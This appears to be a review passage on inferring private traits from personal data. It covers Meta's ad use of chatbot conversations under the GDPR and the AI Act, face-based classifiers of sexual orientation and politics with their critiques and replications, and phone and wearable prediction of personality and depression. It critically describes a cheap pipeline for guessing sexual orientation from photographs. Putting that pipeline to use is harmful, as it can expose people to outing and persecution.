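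MacRumors (2025) reported that users can opt out only by avoiding the assistant, and that the change does not apply in the EU or the UK. Meta says it does not use sensitive topics such as health, politics and sexual orientation to target advertisements, but conversations on other subjects can still carry information about the same traits, as Likes of ordinary pages did in 2013. Pham and colleagues also cite a 2026 OpenAI document on targeted advertising, so the issue is not limited to Meta.

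Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data that reveal, among other things, ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. In August 2022 the Court of Justice extended this to any personal data "liable indirectly to reveal" such information (case C-184/20), as the legal blog Inside Privacy notes. The case concerned the online publication of a spouse's name, from which a reader could deduce a person's sexual orientation (Pinsent Masons, 2022). The law firm Baker McKenzie lists two later rulings on the same issue, one of them against Meta in 2023.

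Zaman and Garimella, following the legal scholars Wachter and Mittelstadt, argue that the GDPR gives people virtually no protection against inferred data. Since the ruling, that claim is too strong for the categories listed in Article 9. But most of the facts in the Reddit test, including age, income and location, are not listed there and are covered only by the weaker rules for ordinary personal data, although a place of birth can indirectly reveal ethnic origin, which is listed.

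## Sexual orientation and politics from photographs

The image studies so far inferred facts about a picture's owner from scenery and objects. Other researchers have tried to guess private traits from the face itself. Wang and Kosinski published the best-known attempt, *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation from facial images*, in 2018. Given one photograph of a gay man and one of a straight man, their model correctly identified the gay man in 81% of pairs. Michal Kosinski also co-wrote both studies of Facebook Likes.

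Two later researchers confirmed that dating photographs carry information about sexual orientation, although they found less of it for men. Most of the dispute is about whether the information comes from facial bone structure or from make-up, glasses and lighting. If it comes from bone structure, any passport photograph could reveal a person's sexual orientation. Otherwise, the risk comes mainly from pictures that people choose and post themselves.

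### The dating-site study

Wang and Kosinski used 35,326 photographs from public profiles on an American dating website. Everyone in the sample was white. The researchers labelled people gay or straight by the sex of the partner each person was seeking, and left out bisexual people.

Wang and Kosinski used VGG-Face, an existing neural network that researchers at the University of Oxford had trained to recognise the same person in different pictures. It turns each cropped face into 4,096 numbers. They compressed these to 500 with singular value decomposition, the method the 2013 study had applied to Likes, then fitted a logistic regression and tested it by cross-validation. Jeremy Howard, a founder of the deep-learning teaching group fast.ai, pointed out that his introductory course starts with the same technique. He said that running such a model takes under 20 seconds on a server that rents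 for $0.90 an hour.

The table gives the AUCs.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Model, one photograph | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Model, five photographs | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Human judges, one photograph | 0.61 | 0.54 |

One version of the abstract gives 0.74 for women instead of 0.71.

The comparison with human judges has the same weakness as the 2015 comparison with friends, since only the model learned from labelled examples. Howard argues that a fair test would first show people many faces labelled with the right answers. The study therefore shows that the model beat untrained judges, which is a weaker result than the one stated in its title.

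### A thousand men

In *Author Note*, a reply to critics last updated in March 2022, Kosinski and Wang describe the accuracy as comparable to that of mammograms. They also calculate what this accuracy would mean in a group of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, with five photographs of each.

| Men with the highest scores | Gay | Straight | Gay men expected in a random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 9 | 1 | 0.7 |
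| Top 30 | 23 | 7 | 2.1 |
| Top 100 | 47 | 53 | 7 |

The model's 91% is an AUC, not the share of men it labels correctly. Some critics overlooked this when they objected that calling every man straight would be right 93% of the time. If the model labels as gay only the 30 men it ranks as most likely to be gay, it labels 946 of the 1,000 men correctly, compared with 930 for calling everyone straight.

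Assuming five clear photographs of every man is generous. With one photograph each and an AUC of 0.81, about 30 of the top 100 men would be gay, under the same bell-curve assumption as in the earlier calculation for Likes.

### Hormones, make-up and camera angles

Wang and Kosinski averaged the faces that the model rated most likely to be gay or straight. The averaged face for gay men had a narrower jaw, a longer nose, a larger forehead and less facial hair than the one for straight men. The averaged face for lesbians had a larger jaw and a smaller forehead than the one for straight women.

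The researchers linked this pattern to the prenatal hormone theory, which attributes same-sex attraction to unusual exposure to male hormones before birth. The same hormones help shape male and female faces, so the theory predicts slightly feminine faces among gay men and slightly masculine ones among lesbians. Wang and Kosinski acknowledged that grooming also differed between the groups, but argued that VGG-Face relies mainly on lasting features, since a network that recognises people has to work despite new haircuts and different lighting. They also found that the outline of the face alone gave an AUC of 0.75 for men and 0.63 for women.

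In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell offered a different explanation. They noticed that the average straight woman in the pictures appeared to wear eyeshadow and the average lesbian didn't, and that the average gay man wore glasses. They then asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions about their appearance and habits, along with questions about their sexual orientation.

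The answers matched the pictures. Lesbians used eyeshadow much less often than straight women. Gay men and women wore glasses more often and were more likely to like how they looked in them. Among men under 31, those attracted only to women were 75% more likely to have a beard, goatee or moustache. But among men in their forties, those attracted to men had as much facial hair as the others. If hormones before birth made gay men's beards sparse, the difference should not disappear in one age group, so fashion is the more likely cause.

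For women, answers to seven of the questions identified the lesbian in 70% of pairs, compared with 71% for the model using one photograph. Eyeshadow use alone identified her in 63% of pairs, and height, a physical trait that differs slightly between the groups, did so in 51%. Grooming and lifestyle could therefore account for the model's accuracy with women, but these results can't show that the model relied on them. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues gave no equivalent figure for men, for whom the model was more accurate.

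Camera angle might explain why the outline of the face was informative, which make-up can't. A picture taken from slightly below enlarges the chin, shortens the nose and shrinks the forehead, all features that Wang and Kosinski described as masculine. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggest that straight men tend to hold the camera low and straight women high, while gay men and lesbians photograph themselves head-on. As evidence, they note that the nostrils are more visible in the average straight man than in the average gay man, and in the average lesbian than in the average straight woman.

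VGG-Face was also more sensitive to temporary features than Wang and Kosinski had assumed. Howard cites a test by Tom White of Victoria University in New Zealand, in which the network's numbers separated happy from neutral faces with an AUC of 0.92, higher than any AUC in the sexual orientation study. In that study's averaged pictures, straight women smiled more than lesbians.

### The Facebook test and standardized pictures

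Kosinski and Wang call the reliance on a dating site "a serious limitation" but give two reasons to think it did not matter much. One is that the model reached a comparable accuracy, 74%, on Facebook profile pictures. Howard describes this test as narrow. The model had to distinguish straight users of the dating site from gay Facebook users who had listed a same-sex partner and liked at least two pages such as "I love being gay". People this open about their orientation may also show it in their pictures.

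Their other reason is that human judges did no better on the dating pictures than judges in earlier studies had done on standardized laboratory photographs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe the earlier research differently, saying that people do no better than chance once researchers control pose, lighting, glasses and make-up. In one study they cite, judges identified gay men with about 58% accuracy from the men's own Facebook pictures, but only 52% from pictures that friends had posted. The drop fits their view that it matters who chose the picture, not which website it came from.

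### Two replications

Leuner's master's thesis at the University of Pretoria, *A Replication Study* (2018), repeated the work with 20,910 photographs from dating sites. The people in them came from many countries, and most were white or Asian. Dawei Wang's dissertation at Northwestern University, *Where Do We Come From?* (2022), used 10,162 photographs of 5,124 men and 21,600 photographs of 10,340 women, all of them white users of one American dating site.

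| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Kosinski, one photograph | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Leuner, one photograph | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Dawei Wang, average over a person's photographs | 0.66 | 0.70 |

Kosinski and Wang call both replications successful, and each did find accuracy well above chance with new pictures. For men, though, both results are far below the original AUC of 0.81. At an AUC of 0.68, the top 100 in the group of 1,000 men would contain about 17 gay men instead of 30.

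Leuner's figures may even be too high. His first site had too few gay users, so he added one site for gay men and another for gay women. These two sites supplied about 90% of the photographs he downloaded of gay men and 93% of those of gay women, while all the straight users came from the first site. Any difference between the websites would therefore look like a difference between gay and straight people. Leuner mentions that dating sites may compress pictures differently and that a model could easily detect the traces. If the sites attracted users from different countries, the model could have used ethnicity too.

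Leuner's results for several photographs per person need even more caution. With three photographs, the AUC rose to 0.78 for men and 0.88 for women. He describes splitting the data at random and mentions no step to keep each person's pictures together. If pictures of the same woman ended up in both the training and test data, the model could score well by recognising her, which VGG-Face was built to do. Dawei Wang kept each person's pictures together and used a single website, so his figures are more reliable. With five photographs, he reached an AUC of 0.80 for men and 0.73 for women.

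### Beards, glasses and head position

Leuner also tried to find out which cues the model used. In his sample, 57% of straight men had visible facial hair, against 44% of gay men. When he built a new sample in which half of each group had facial hair, the AUC for men was 0.67, almost the same as before. He did the same with glasses and again got 0.67.

The glasses result is not very informative, because gay and straight men wore glasses at the same rate (20%), which left no difference to remove. Among women, 20% of lesbians and 4% of straight women wore glasses, but too few straight women did for Leuner to run the test. Given one lesbian and one straight woman, guessing that the one with glasses is the lesbian, and flipping a coin when both or neither wear them, would give an AUC of 0.58.

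Facial hair is the more interesting case, since it is a real cue that hardly seemed to matter. A short calculation explains why. Let d be the gap between the average scores of gay and straight men, measured in standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves of equal spread,

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. If a model combines several independent cues in the best way, their gaps add up as squares:

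d² = d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + …

Leuner's full model has an AUC of 0.68, which corresponds to a d of 0.66. Facial hair alone gives an AUC of 0.565, or a d of about 0.23. If the model had made full use of facial hair and that cue were then removed, the remaining d would be √(0.66² − 0.23²), or 0.62, and the AUC would fall from 0.68 to 0.67, the figure Leuner obtained. His result is what one would expect from a model that used facial hair as fully as possible, along with other cues. Removing one of many weak cues barely changes a model's accuracy, and the accuracy that remains is not evidence of biology.

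Leuner's figures show weak correlations between head position and sexual orientation, although he concludes that the two are not correlated. The largest was 0.16, for how far men tilted their heads to one side. On its own, that would give an AUC of about 0.59, compared with 0.68 for the whole model. For the up-and-down angle that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had in mind, the correlation was 0.10 for women and 0.03 for men. Leuner had already discarded pictures with an angle of more than 10 degrees, so the test excluded the most informative ones.

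In another test, he used portraits that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had taken of themselves, once styled to look stereotypically straight and once stereotypically gay. His models gave both portraits of each person the same label. But the test included only three people, and VGG-Face is meant to produce similar numbers for the same face regardless of styling.

### Shape without colour, and colour without shape

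Two models that each received only part of the picture were more revealing. One used only distances between points on the eyes, eyebrows, nose, mouth and outline of the face, so it had no information about colour, make-up or background. Its AUC was 0.62 for men and 0.72 for women. The other used pictures that Leuner had blurred down to 25 coloured squares, too coarse for anyone to make out a jaw or a nose. Its AUC was 0.63 for men and 0.72 for women.

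Blurred colour was thus as informative as face shape. If the two kinds of information are independent, the formula gives a combined AUC of 0.67 for men, close to the full model's 0.68. In that case, subtle features of facial structure that only a deep network could detect would add little.

The shape model is the best remaining support for a biological explanation, but the facial distances it uses also change when someone smiles or tilts the camera. Its details did not replicate either, though a biological difference in jaws should show up in both the original sample and Leuner's. The outline of the face was at least as informative as any other part in the original study but among the least informative in Leuner's data, where the eyes were most informative for women and the nose was useless for men.

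To look for information outside the face, Dawei Wang cropped his pictures exactly as Wang and Kosinski had done and covered the centre with a growing rectangle, until only a thin border, 3.3% of the picture's area, was left. The model still did better than chance for both men and women. Wang and Kosinski had argued from heat maps that their classifier ignored the background. Howard points out that such maps show which areas matter more, but not by how much or why. The border test proves that the cropped pictures still contained useful background, though not that the original model used it.

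The border may be of little use for judging one person's orientation, even though its effect is statistically clear in thousands of people. Dawei Wang describes the effect as large, with standardized differences of 0.76 for women and 1.07 for men. If these were gaps between gay and straight people, they would correspond to AUCs of 0.70 and 0.78. Those AUCs equal or exceed what his model achieved with the whole picture, so the standardized differences must measure something else.

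He also found that gay men's photographs were brighter than straight men's, and that lesbians' were darker than straight women's. Wang and Kosinski had suggested that testosterone might explain why straight men's faces looked darker. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues thought sunlight was a more likely explanation, since the straight men in their survey were 29% more likely to work outdoors. But in Dawei Wang's data, the background differed in brightness by about as much as the face did. Neither testosterone nor a tan would affect the background, so the pictures as a whole were lighter or darker, perhaps because of where people took them or which filters they used. Sexual orientation accounted for less than 1% of the variation in brightness.

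Smiles, glasses, head position and other separately measured visible features gave an AUC of 0.61 for women and 0.55 for men, compared with 0.70 and 0.66 for the full model. These features therefore leave a good part of the model's accuracy unexplained. The rest could come from grooming that they did not cover, from the background, or from the face, and nobody has yet separated these sources.

### An unresolved question about the original data

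Researchers who reanalysed the data from the 2018 study report problems with it in *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, a blog post that the statistician Andrew Gelman published at the request of an anonymous psychologist. They reordered the posted data at random and repeated the published procedure for selecting users. In five million attempts, they never obtained fewer than 3,994 gay men or 3,760 lesbians, but the 2018 study reports 3,947 and 3,441. In a later version of the data, a model fitted after one such reordering had AUCs below 0.57.

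Gelman thinks the sample was probably not put together quite as the article describes, but he rejects the analysts' view that only one explanation is possible. He did not run the code himself. The posted data also differ from the originals, because Wang and Kosinski added random noise to protect people's identities and warned that results might change slightly. An AUC close to 0.5 can arise by accident, for example if the data are reordered and faces no longer match their labels.

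Dawei Wang collected his own pictures, so his results make it unlikely that the whole finding is an artefact. They don't show whether the original 0.81 for men was right, and neither replication came near it with one photograph. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, about 0.66 to 0.68 is the safer estimate for men.

### Whose photographs are at risk?

The evidence supports the claim that a simple model, given the dating-profile pictures chosen by one openly gay and one straight person, can tell which is which about two-thirds to three-quarters of the time. It doesn't show that the model infers sexual orientation from inborn facial structure. Kosinski and Wang now say that they neither designed nor intended the study as a test of the hormone theory, but in the same document they call the match with that theory perhaps the most important reason to trust the classifier. The match is a reason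 to trust it only if the differences in the pictures are biological, which is disputed.

Kosinski and Wang also argue that the threat to privacy remains even if every cue comes from grooming or lifestyle, because people make many such choices without thinking and might have to change how they live to remove the cues. This is a good argument when someone's pictures resemble those on the dating site. It applies less clearly to a gay man who hides his orientation, because he may dress, pose and choose pictures much as straight men around him do. Neither the photograph studies nor the 2013 study of Likes tested such men.

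The source of the cues also determines which photographs a government could use. Kosinski and Wang warn about surveillance cameras and state databases as well as social media. A model that depends on flattering angles, chosen backgrounds and filters should do much worse on identity photographs, where the state prescribes the pose and lighting. If the model relied on facial structure instead, identity photographs would reveal as much as those on a dating profile.

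In the published version of his work, *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022), Dawei Wang reports that three numbers, the average brightness of the red, green and blue in a picture, were enough to classify sexual orientation better than chance. He concludes that masking or blurring one's face can't effectively prevent exposure and that companies and governments must provide the protection. His results rule out complete protection by these methods. But when Leuner reduced each picture to a single coloured pixel, classification was barely better than chance with one picture per person. Heavy blurring therefore probably removes most of the risk to an individual, though it also leaves little reason to post the picture.

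### Politics, personality and crime

Researchers have applied the same method to other traits. The 2021 study *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* used a similar ready-made network. According to Dawei Wang, it predicted political orientation from Facebook and dating-site pictures with an AUC of over 0.70.

Age, sex and ethnicity are further proxy cues for politics, because a face shows them approximately and political views differ between these groups. Suppose that 60% of the conservatives in a sample are men and 60% of the liberals are women. A model that detected only sex would have an AUC of 0.60 without learning any other difference between conservative and liberal faces. Researchers can remove these cues by comparing only people of the same age, sex and ethnicity. If the full model had an AUC of 0.70 and sex were one independent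 cue among several, matching people by sex would lower it to about 0.68.

The accuracy that remains after this control may not come from facial structure. A conservative and a liberal of the same age, sex and ethnicity may wear different glasses, smile differently or take their pictures in different places. Photographing everyone in a laboratory, with the same camera, lighting, pose and expression, removes many of these differences. The table compares the controls.

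| Control | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Matching by age, sex and ethnicity | Average differences between these groups | Grooming, expression, camera angle, background |
| Balancing facial hair or glasses | That one cue | All other cues |
| Using only distances between facial points | Colour, make-up, background | Expression, camera angle, face shape |
| Covering the face | Most or all of the face | Background and lighting |
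| Taking standardized laboratory photographs | Choice of picture, pose, lighting, background | Age, sex, ethnicity, haircut, tan, face shape |

Even standardized photographs of matched people, the strictest combination of controls, would show traces of how those people live, such as a tan or a change in weight. Accurate predictions from such photographs would therefore show that the face carries information, but not that people are born with the features that reveal it.

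Claims about inferring personality from faces have the same problem. Dawei Wang cites a 2020 study by Kachur and colleagues, who wrote that machine learning could reveal personality profiles from fixed facial features. They also admitted that they could not attribute everything their networks detected to those features. As with Likes, some of the accuracy could come from recognising a person's age and sex.

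Agüera y Arcas and colleagues mention a 2016 paper, which had not been peer reviewed, in which two computer scientists in China claimed almost 90% accuracy at identifying criminals from identity photographs. Leuner treats the paper as a modern example of physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from faces. Kosinski and Wang agree that physiognomists relied on superstition and racism, but maintain that physiognomy's main claim, that faces reveal something about character, was partly right. The photographs in these studies do reveal something about the people in them, but so far much of that information has come from how people present themselves, and very little has been shown to come from their facial features.

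### The European ban

Article 5(1)(g) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Biometric data include facial images that software has processed to extract a person's characteristics. The ban applies whether or not the system labels a person correctly.

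The list does not include personality, so this provision doesn't cover a company that scores applicants' extraversion from video, although other rules may apply. It also doesn't cover guesses from Likes or written posts, because these aren't biometric data, though the GDPR's rules on sensitive data still cover many of those guesses. The provision may also miss some guesses from photographs, because a model that used only the background would arguably not be using biometric data. Dawei Wang's border test suggests that such a model could do slightly better than chance.

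A ban in Europe can't protect people elsewhere. In 2018, Leuner counted at least eight countries where homosexuality or homosexual acts were punishable by death. Kosinski and Wang doubt that privacy law can stop hackers or foreign intelligence services, and argue that gay people's safety depends more on tolerance and the protection of their human rights.

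## Personality and mood from phones and wearables

People choose which photographs to post and which pages to like, so models trained on those records partly measure how people present themselves. Phone logs reflect self-presentation less, since hardly anyone thinks about their image when they unlock a phone. Passive sensing means collecting such data from a phone or wearable without asking the person any questions.

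In *Predicting personality from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones*, Stachl, Au and colleagues (2020) used 30 days of passively collected phone logs from 624 volunteers to predict their Big Five traits. The volunteers were mostly well educated, with an average age of 23.6. They filled in a 300-statement questionnaire, so measurement error limits these results less than it did in the studies that used ten statements.

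### From a log to a feature

The researchers' Android app recorded about 25 million events, such as calls, app starts, songs, photos and locations. It stored the length of text messages but not their content. A model can't easily compare people on raw lists of events, so the researchers turned each list into features, numbers that each summarise one aspect of a person's behaviour.

Suppose a volunteer first uses her phone at 7:00, 7:10 and 6:50 on three weekdays. The average, 7:00, is one variable. The standard deviation, 10 minutes, is another and measures how regular her mornings are. The same calculations for weekends, for the last use of the day and for calls at night give many more. Stachl and colleagues calculated 15,692 variables in this way and used 1,821 of them as predictors.

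Locations need an extra step. Software first groups the coordinates into places where the person spends time, then calculates, for example, how evenly the person divides their time among those places. A common measure is normalized entropy:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ) / ln n

Here n is the number of places, and p₁ to pₙ are the shares of time spent in each. H is 1 for someone who divides their time equally among the places and close to 0 for someone who is nearly always in one place. A student who spends 50% of her time at home, 30% on campus and 20% at a gym has an H of 0.94. If those shares were 90%, 5% and 5%, her H would be 0.36. It would be the same whether she stayed at home because she was depressed or because she had broken her leg.

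### Personality from 30 days of phone use

The table compares the correlations with self-reports to those for Likes in 2013.

| Trait | Phone logs | Likes, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Openness | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Agreeableness | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Neuroticism | Only two of six narrower facets predicted | 0.30 |

Stachl and colleagues report 0.37 for the broad traits in their abstract, but that is the value for extraversion, the best-predicted trait. They also describe their accuracy as similar to that of earlier social media studies, but that comparison includes only the models that beat a simple baseline, which excludes agreeableness and most of neuroticism.

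Calls, especially at night, were the best predictors of extraversion. Conscientious people started and stopped using their phones earlier in the day and kept more regular hours. The model predicted that people who unplugged their phones with the battery above 60% would love order more. Stachl and colleagues warn against generalising from single features like this one.

Calls are a more convincing cue than the Like for curly fries, because sociable people should make more calls. Other features may be proxy cues. For example, people who rarely opened sports news apps scored higher on openness, which may partly reflect a difference between men and women. The researchers left gender and age out of the predictors, but a model can still partly infer them from the apps people use.

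People can't easily hide such cues. Apps need the phone owner's permission to collect some types of data, but Stachl and colleagues cite evidence that many apps bypass the permission system.

### Depression and movement

Personality is fairly stable, so one score per person is enough to train a model, but mood changes, so researchers need to measure it repeatedly. StudentLife, a 2014 project that followed 48 students at Dartmouth College for 10 weeks, became a template for this work. Phone location data could plausibly reveal depression, which often brings fatigue and a loss of interest and so may lead a student to go out less.

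*The Relation Between Passively Collected GPS Mobility Metrics and Depressive Symptoms* (Terhorst, Knauer and colleagues, 2024) pooled 19 studies with 2,930 people. In the pooled data, the number of places a person visited correlated at −0.11 with depression scores, compared with −0.38 in the StudentLife data, which one of the 19 studies used. For time spent at home, the correlation was 0.10 in the pooled data and 0.22 in the StudentLife data. The early StudentLife result was uncertain because, with 48 people, a correlation of −0.38 is compatible with any true value between about −0.60 and −0.11.

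Total distance travelled had the strongest pooled correlation, −0.25, enough to order about 58 of 100 random pairs of people correctly. The true correlation may be weaker, because Terhorst and colleagues found signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished, and 15 of the 19 studies were too small to detect a correlation of 0.20 reliably.

### From one campus to a whole country

In *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well*, Müller, Chen and colleagues (2021) used location data to try to predict which users of MindDoc, an app for recording mood and symptoms, had at least mild depressive symptoms. They applied the same procedure to a uniform group of 57 students on one campus and a mixed group of 5,262 users across the United States. The AUC was 0.82 for the students and 0.57 for the larger group, slightly below the 0.59 achieved with demographic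 data alone.

Suppose an app sets its threshold so that it wrongly flags 10% of people without symptoms. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal spread, a model with an AUC of 0.82 flags about half of the people with symptoms, while a model with an AUC of 0.57 flags only 15% of them.

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the drop. If about half of the 57 students had symptoms, the range around their result is roughly 0.71 to 0.93. Müller and colleagues therefore tested whether the students' figure was high because they were a uniform group. They divided the national sample into more uniform subgroups, by characteristics such as age, gender and education, and trained a separate model for each. The average AUC was 0.52, and the best was 0.65. Grouping people by how they moved didn't help either, and neither did restricting the analysis to people with more location data.

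A likely reason is that the people within each subgroup were still much less alike than students on one campus. Two women in their late twenties may live in different cities and have different jobs, but the students shared a campus and a timetable. A student who stays in her room all week is probably missing lectures, whereas someone elsewhere with the same location data may work from home.

The student model may also have used a proxy cue. One of its most predictive features was the number of location records, which was lower for students with more symptoms. That number depends partly on movement but can also depend on a phone's settings and battery.

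### Old detectors on new students

Conditions change from year to year, even on a single campus. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *GLOBEM Dataset*, tested how well depression detectors work when conditions change in this way. They recorded students at one American university for 10 weeks every spring from 2018 to 2021. Each year's group had between 137 and 218 members, and 497 people took part in all, some in more than one year. A phone app recorded location, screen use, calls and nearby Bluetooth devices, and a Fitbit recorded steps and sleep.

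The labels came from short weekly questionnaires and a longer one at the end of term. Xu and colleagues counted every report of at least mild symptoms as a case, which included 47% of the weekly reports and 40% of the end-of-term reports. The detectors therefore had to recognise common low mood and anxiety rather than clinically diagnosed conditions.

The researchers rebuilt nine published depression detectors and compared them with nine newer methods, including their own method, Reorder, that are meant to work across different datasets. Every prediction used the previous 28 days of data. The table shows the balanced accuracy of five of the methods. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of people with symptoms whom the detector flags and the share of people without symptoms whom it doesn't flag. A detector that gives everyone the same answer scores 0.50.

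| What the detector uses | Same people, later weeks | A year left out of training | Returning students, another year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules combining several sensors | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| One model per sensor, then combined | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Location and screen use | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Location only | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reorder | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The nine published detectors scored between 0.53 and 0.69 when tested on later weeks of data from people already in the training data. When tested on a year left out of training, they scored between 0.50 and 0.54, and the detector that had done best on the first test did no better than guessing. Reorder scored highest of all 18 methods on a new year, at 0.547. Given 100 students with symptoms and 100 without, it would classify about 109 of the 200 correctly, compared with 100 for guessing. Xu and colleagues call this far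 from good enough for practical use.

The pandemic made the test harder. Students in the 2020 and 2021 groups took about half as many steps a day as those before them, so a model that had learned to associate few steps with depression could wrongly flag healthy students in those years. The measurements were also only weakly related to depression. The strongest correlations that held in all four years, for short sleep and night-time phone use, were a little above 0.1.

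### Recognising the person instead of the mood

Another experiment by Xu and colleagues helps explain the high scores on familiar people. They treated each student's data from each year as a separate identity, 705 in all, and trained a model to identify which one a day's data belonged to. With 50 days of training data for each identity, the model was right 46% of the time, compared with 0.14% for guessing.

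A depression detector can exploit this by learning that a student with a certain walk to campus and certain sleeping hours usually reports symptoms. It can then repeat that answer whenever the same pattern appears, without detecting anything about her current mood. This is a form of leakage, in which information about the test answers reaches the model during training. The GLOBEM test on later weeks has the further weakness that its training and testing periods probably overlapped, because students answered weekly but each prediction used four weeks of data.

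How much can leakage add? Let b be the share of the variation in mood ratings that comes from lasting differences between people. A model that only recognises each person and predicts their usual mood explains that share:

R² = b

R² is the share of the variation that a model explains. It is negative if the model does worse than predicting the average for everyone. If half of the variation comes from differences between people, a model can reach an R² of 0.50 (a correlation of about 0.71) without using any information about good and bad days.

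Phanord, Ruzic and colleagues (2026) measured the effect directly in *Digital phenotyping of affect and stress in emerging adults*. For up to a year, 24 students rated their happiness, sadness, interest, irritability and stress once a day while their iPhones recorded movement and phone use. The researchers then trained models on different information and split the data in two ways.

| Information given to the model | How the researchers split the data | R² across the five ratings |
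|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Random days | 0.14 to 0.38 |
| Only the person's identity | Random days | 0.17 to 0.50 |
| Identity and behaviour | Random days | 0.18 to 0.49 |
| Behaviour | Whole people held out | −0.11 to 0.01 |

When the model was tested on randomly chosen days, its predictions of happiness from behaviour correlated at 0.63 with the students' ratings, which would be an excellent result for any trait in this field. When it was tested on students left out of the training data, it was useless. A model given only each student's identity predicted better than the behaviour model, and adding behaviour to identity made almost no difference. A model trained on some 20 people may fail on new ones simply because the sample is too small, but the results still show how misleading a random split can be.

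The personality study by Stachl and colleagues doesn't have this problem. Each volunteer had a single set of trait scores, so cross-validation tested the model on people it had not seen. The model could still be less accurate in another country or with other phones.

### Telling people apart and noticing a bad week

Testing a model on people whose data were not used to train it is the right test if the model is meant to find depressed people in a population, but not if it is meant to warn someone who is getting worse. Terhorst and colleagues explain the difference with time spent at home. A between-person correlation shows whether people who stay at home more tend to be more depressed than others. A within-person correlation shows whether someone tends to be more depressed in the weeks when they stay at home more.

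A correlation between people can even have the opposite sign from the correlation within one person over time. Suppose Dana spends 80% of her time at home and usually scores 9 on a depression questionnaire, while Omar spends 50% of his time at home and usually scores 3. Between them, more time at home goes with more depression. But if both have exhausting jobs, each may feel better in a week spent at home. An app that had learned only from comparisons between people would then raise an alarm when Dana spent more time at home, even though she felt better.

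A model that can tell people apart may be useless for detecting changes within a person. If it rates Dana at 9 and Omar at 3 every week, it ranks them correctly but misses every relapse. To test for change, researchers should subtract each person's usual level from the ratings and check whether the model predicts the remaining ups and downs in later weeks. A warning system can use a person's past data, so the same person can fairly appear in both the training and test data. But the system must do better than a baseline that always predicts the person will feel the same as usual.

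Phone data have not passed this test convincingly. Terhorst and colleagues found only three studies with within-person correlations, and the results differed too much to pool. Phanord and colleagues trained a separate model for each student and combined all the predictions, which gave an R² of 0.22 to 0.54. The same models without any behavioural data reached 0.16 to 0.50, because the combined figure includes the differences between students. When the researchers calculated R² separately for each part of the cross-validation, it was negative for all five ratings.

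The behaviours that best predicted happiness also differed between students. How often a student unlocked the phone was the most common predictor, but it was among the four most important features for only half of them. An app might therefore need months of data from a new user to learn that person's pattern. Phanord and colleagues had about 116 usable days per student and still think more may be necessary.

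### A minute of talking

Ringwald and colleagues tested both kinds of prediction by having language models score short spoken diaries for mental health problems. Averaged over five types of problem, the models' scores correlated with daily self-reports at 0.42 between people and 0.28 within people. The models did best on negative emotions such as anxiety and sadness, with correlations of 0.61 between people and 0.43 within people.

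The between-person average is higher than the strongest pooled correlation between movement and depression, which was 0.25 in size. Terhorst and colleagues could not pool any within-person results for phones, so there is no phone figure to compare with the 0.28. The diary scores avoid the leakage described above, because the models worked zero-shot and never learned which participants usually reported symptoms. However, the between-person figure benefits from the statistical method, which removes some day-to-day noise by estimating each person's typical level.

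Ringwald and colleagues also compared the diaries with clinical interviews. Scores for negative emotions correlated at 0.60 with symptoms of depression and anxiety disorders. Scores for antagonism, which includes hostile and manipulative behaviour, didn't match the interviewers' ratings. The researchers suggest that people don't bring up such behaviour unless someone asks. The participants' own daily ratings of antagonism didn't match the interviews either.

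The comparison slightly favors diaries, because participants were asked to write about how they had felt, so the models were partly matching one self-report with another. Diaries also require cooperation. Phanord and colleagues point out that depressed people may lose the motivation to answer daily questions, and a phone keeps recording after they stop. Passive sensing would be most valuable for people who no longer respond, but it can also be used to monitor people who never wanted to disclose their mood.

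### Models trained on millions of wearers

Since 2025, researchers have tried to overcome these problems with language models and much larger datasets. In *TimeSRL*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe a person's recent behaviour in words, such as a routine breaking down, and then predict symptoms from the description alone. The idea is that "sleeping much less than usual" has a similar meaning in every group, whereas the raw numbers vary between devices and years. Training rewarded the model when its description led to an accurate prediction.

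When predicting anxiety and depression in groups left out of training, the method with a language model had an average error 3 to 10% smaller than strong methods without one. This is progress on the hardest part of the problem, but the gain is small. If an older method missed by 1.5 points on average, a 10% improvement would reduce that to 1.35.

Other studies rely on large amounts of data. In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*, Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues (2026) introduced SensorFM, a Google model trained on wearable data from five million people. They hid parts of each recording and trained the model to fill them in, which requires no questionnaires. They then used the patterns it had learned to predict 35 health and lifestyle measures, eight of them related to mental health, in 13,985 other people.

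SensorFM did better than traditional hand-made features on 34 of 35 tasks, but better than demographic facts alone on only 24 of 30. Larger versions trained on more data also did better, and the average AUC rose by 0.09 from the smallest to the largest. The tasks range from heart disease to sleep, so these totals don't measure how well the model detects depression.

Adding a person's demographic details also improved the largest version less than the smaller ones. Narayanswamy and colleagues suggest that the largest version had already learned such traits from the sensor data. Some of its accuracy may therefore depend on age and gender, as with predictions from Likes.

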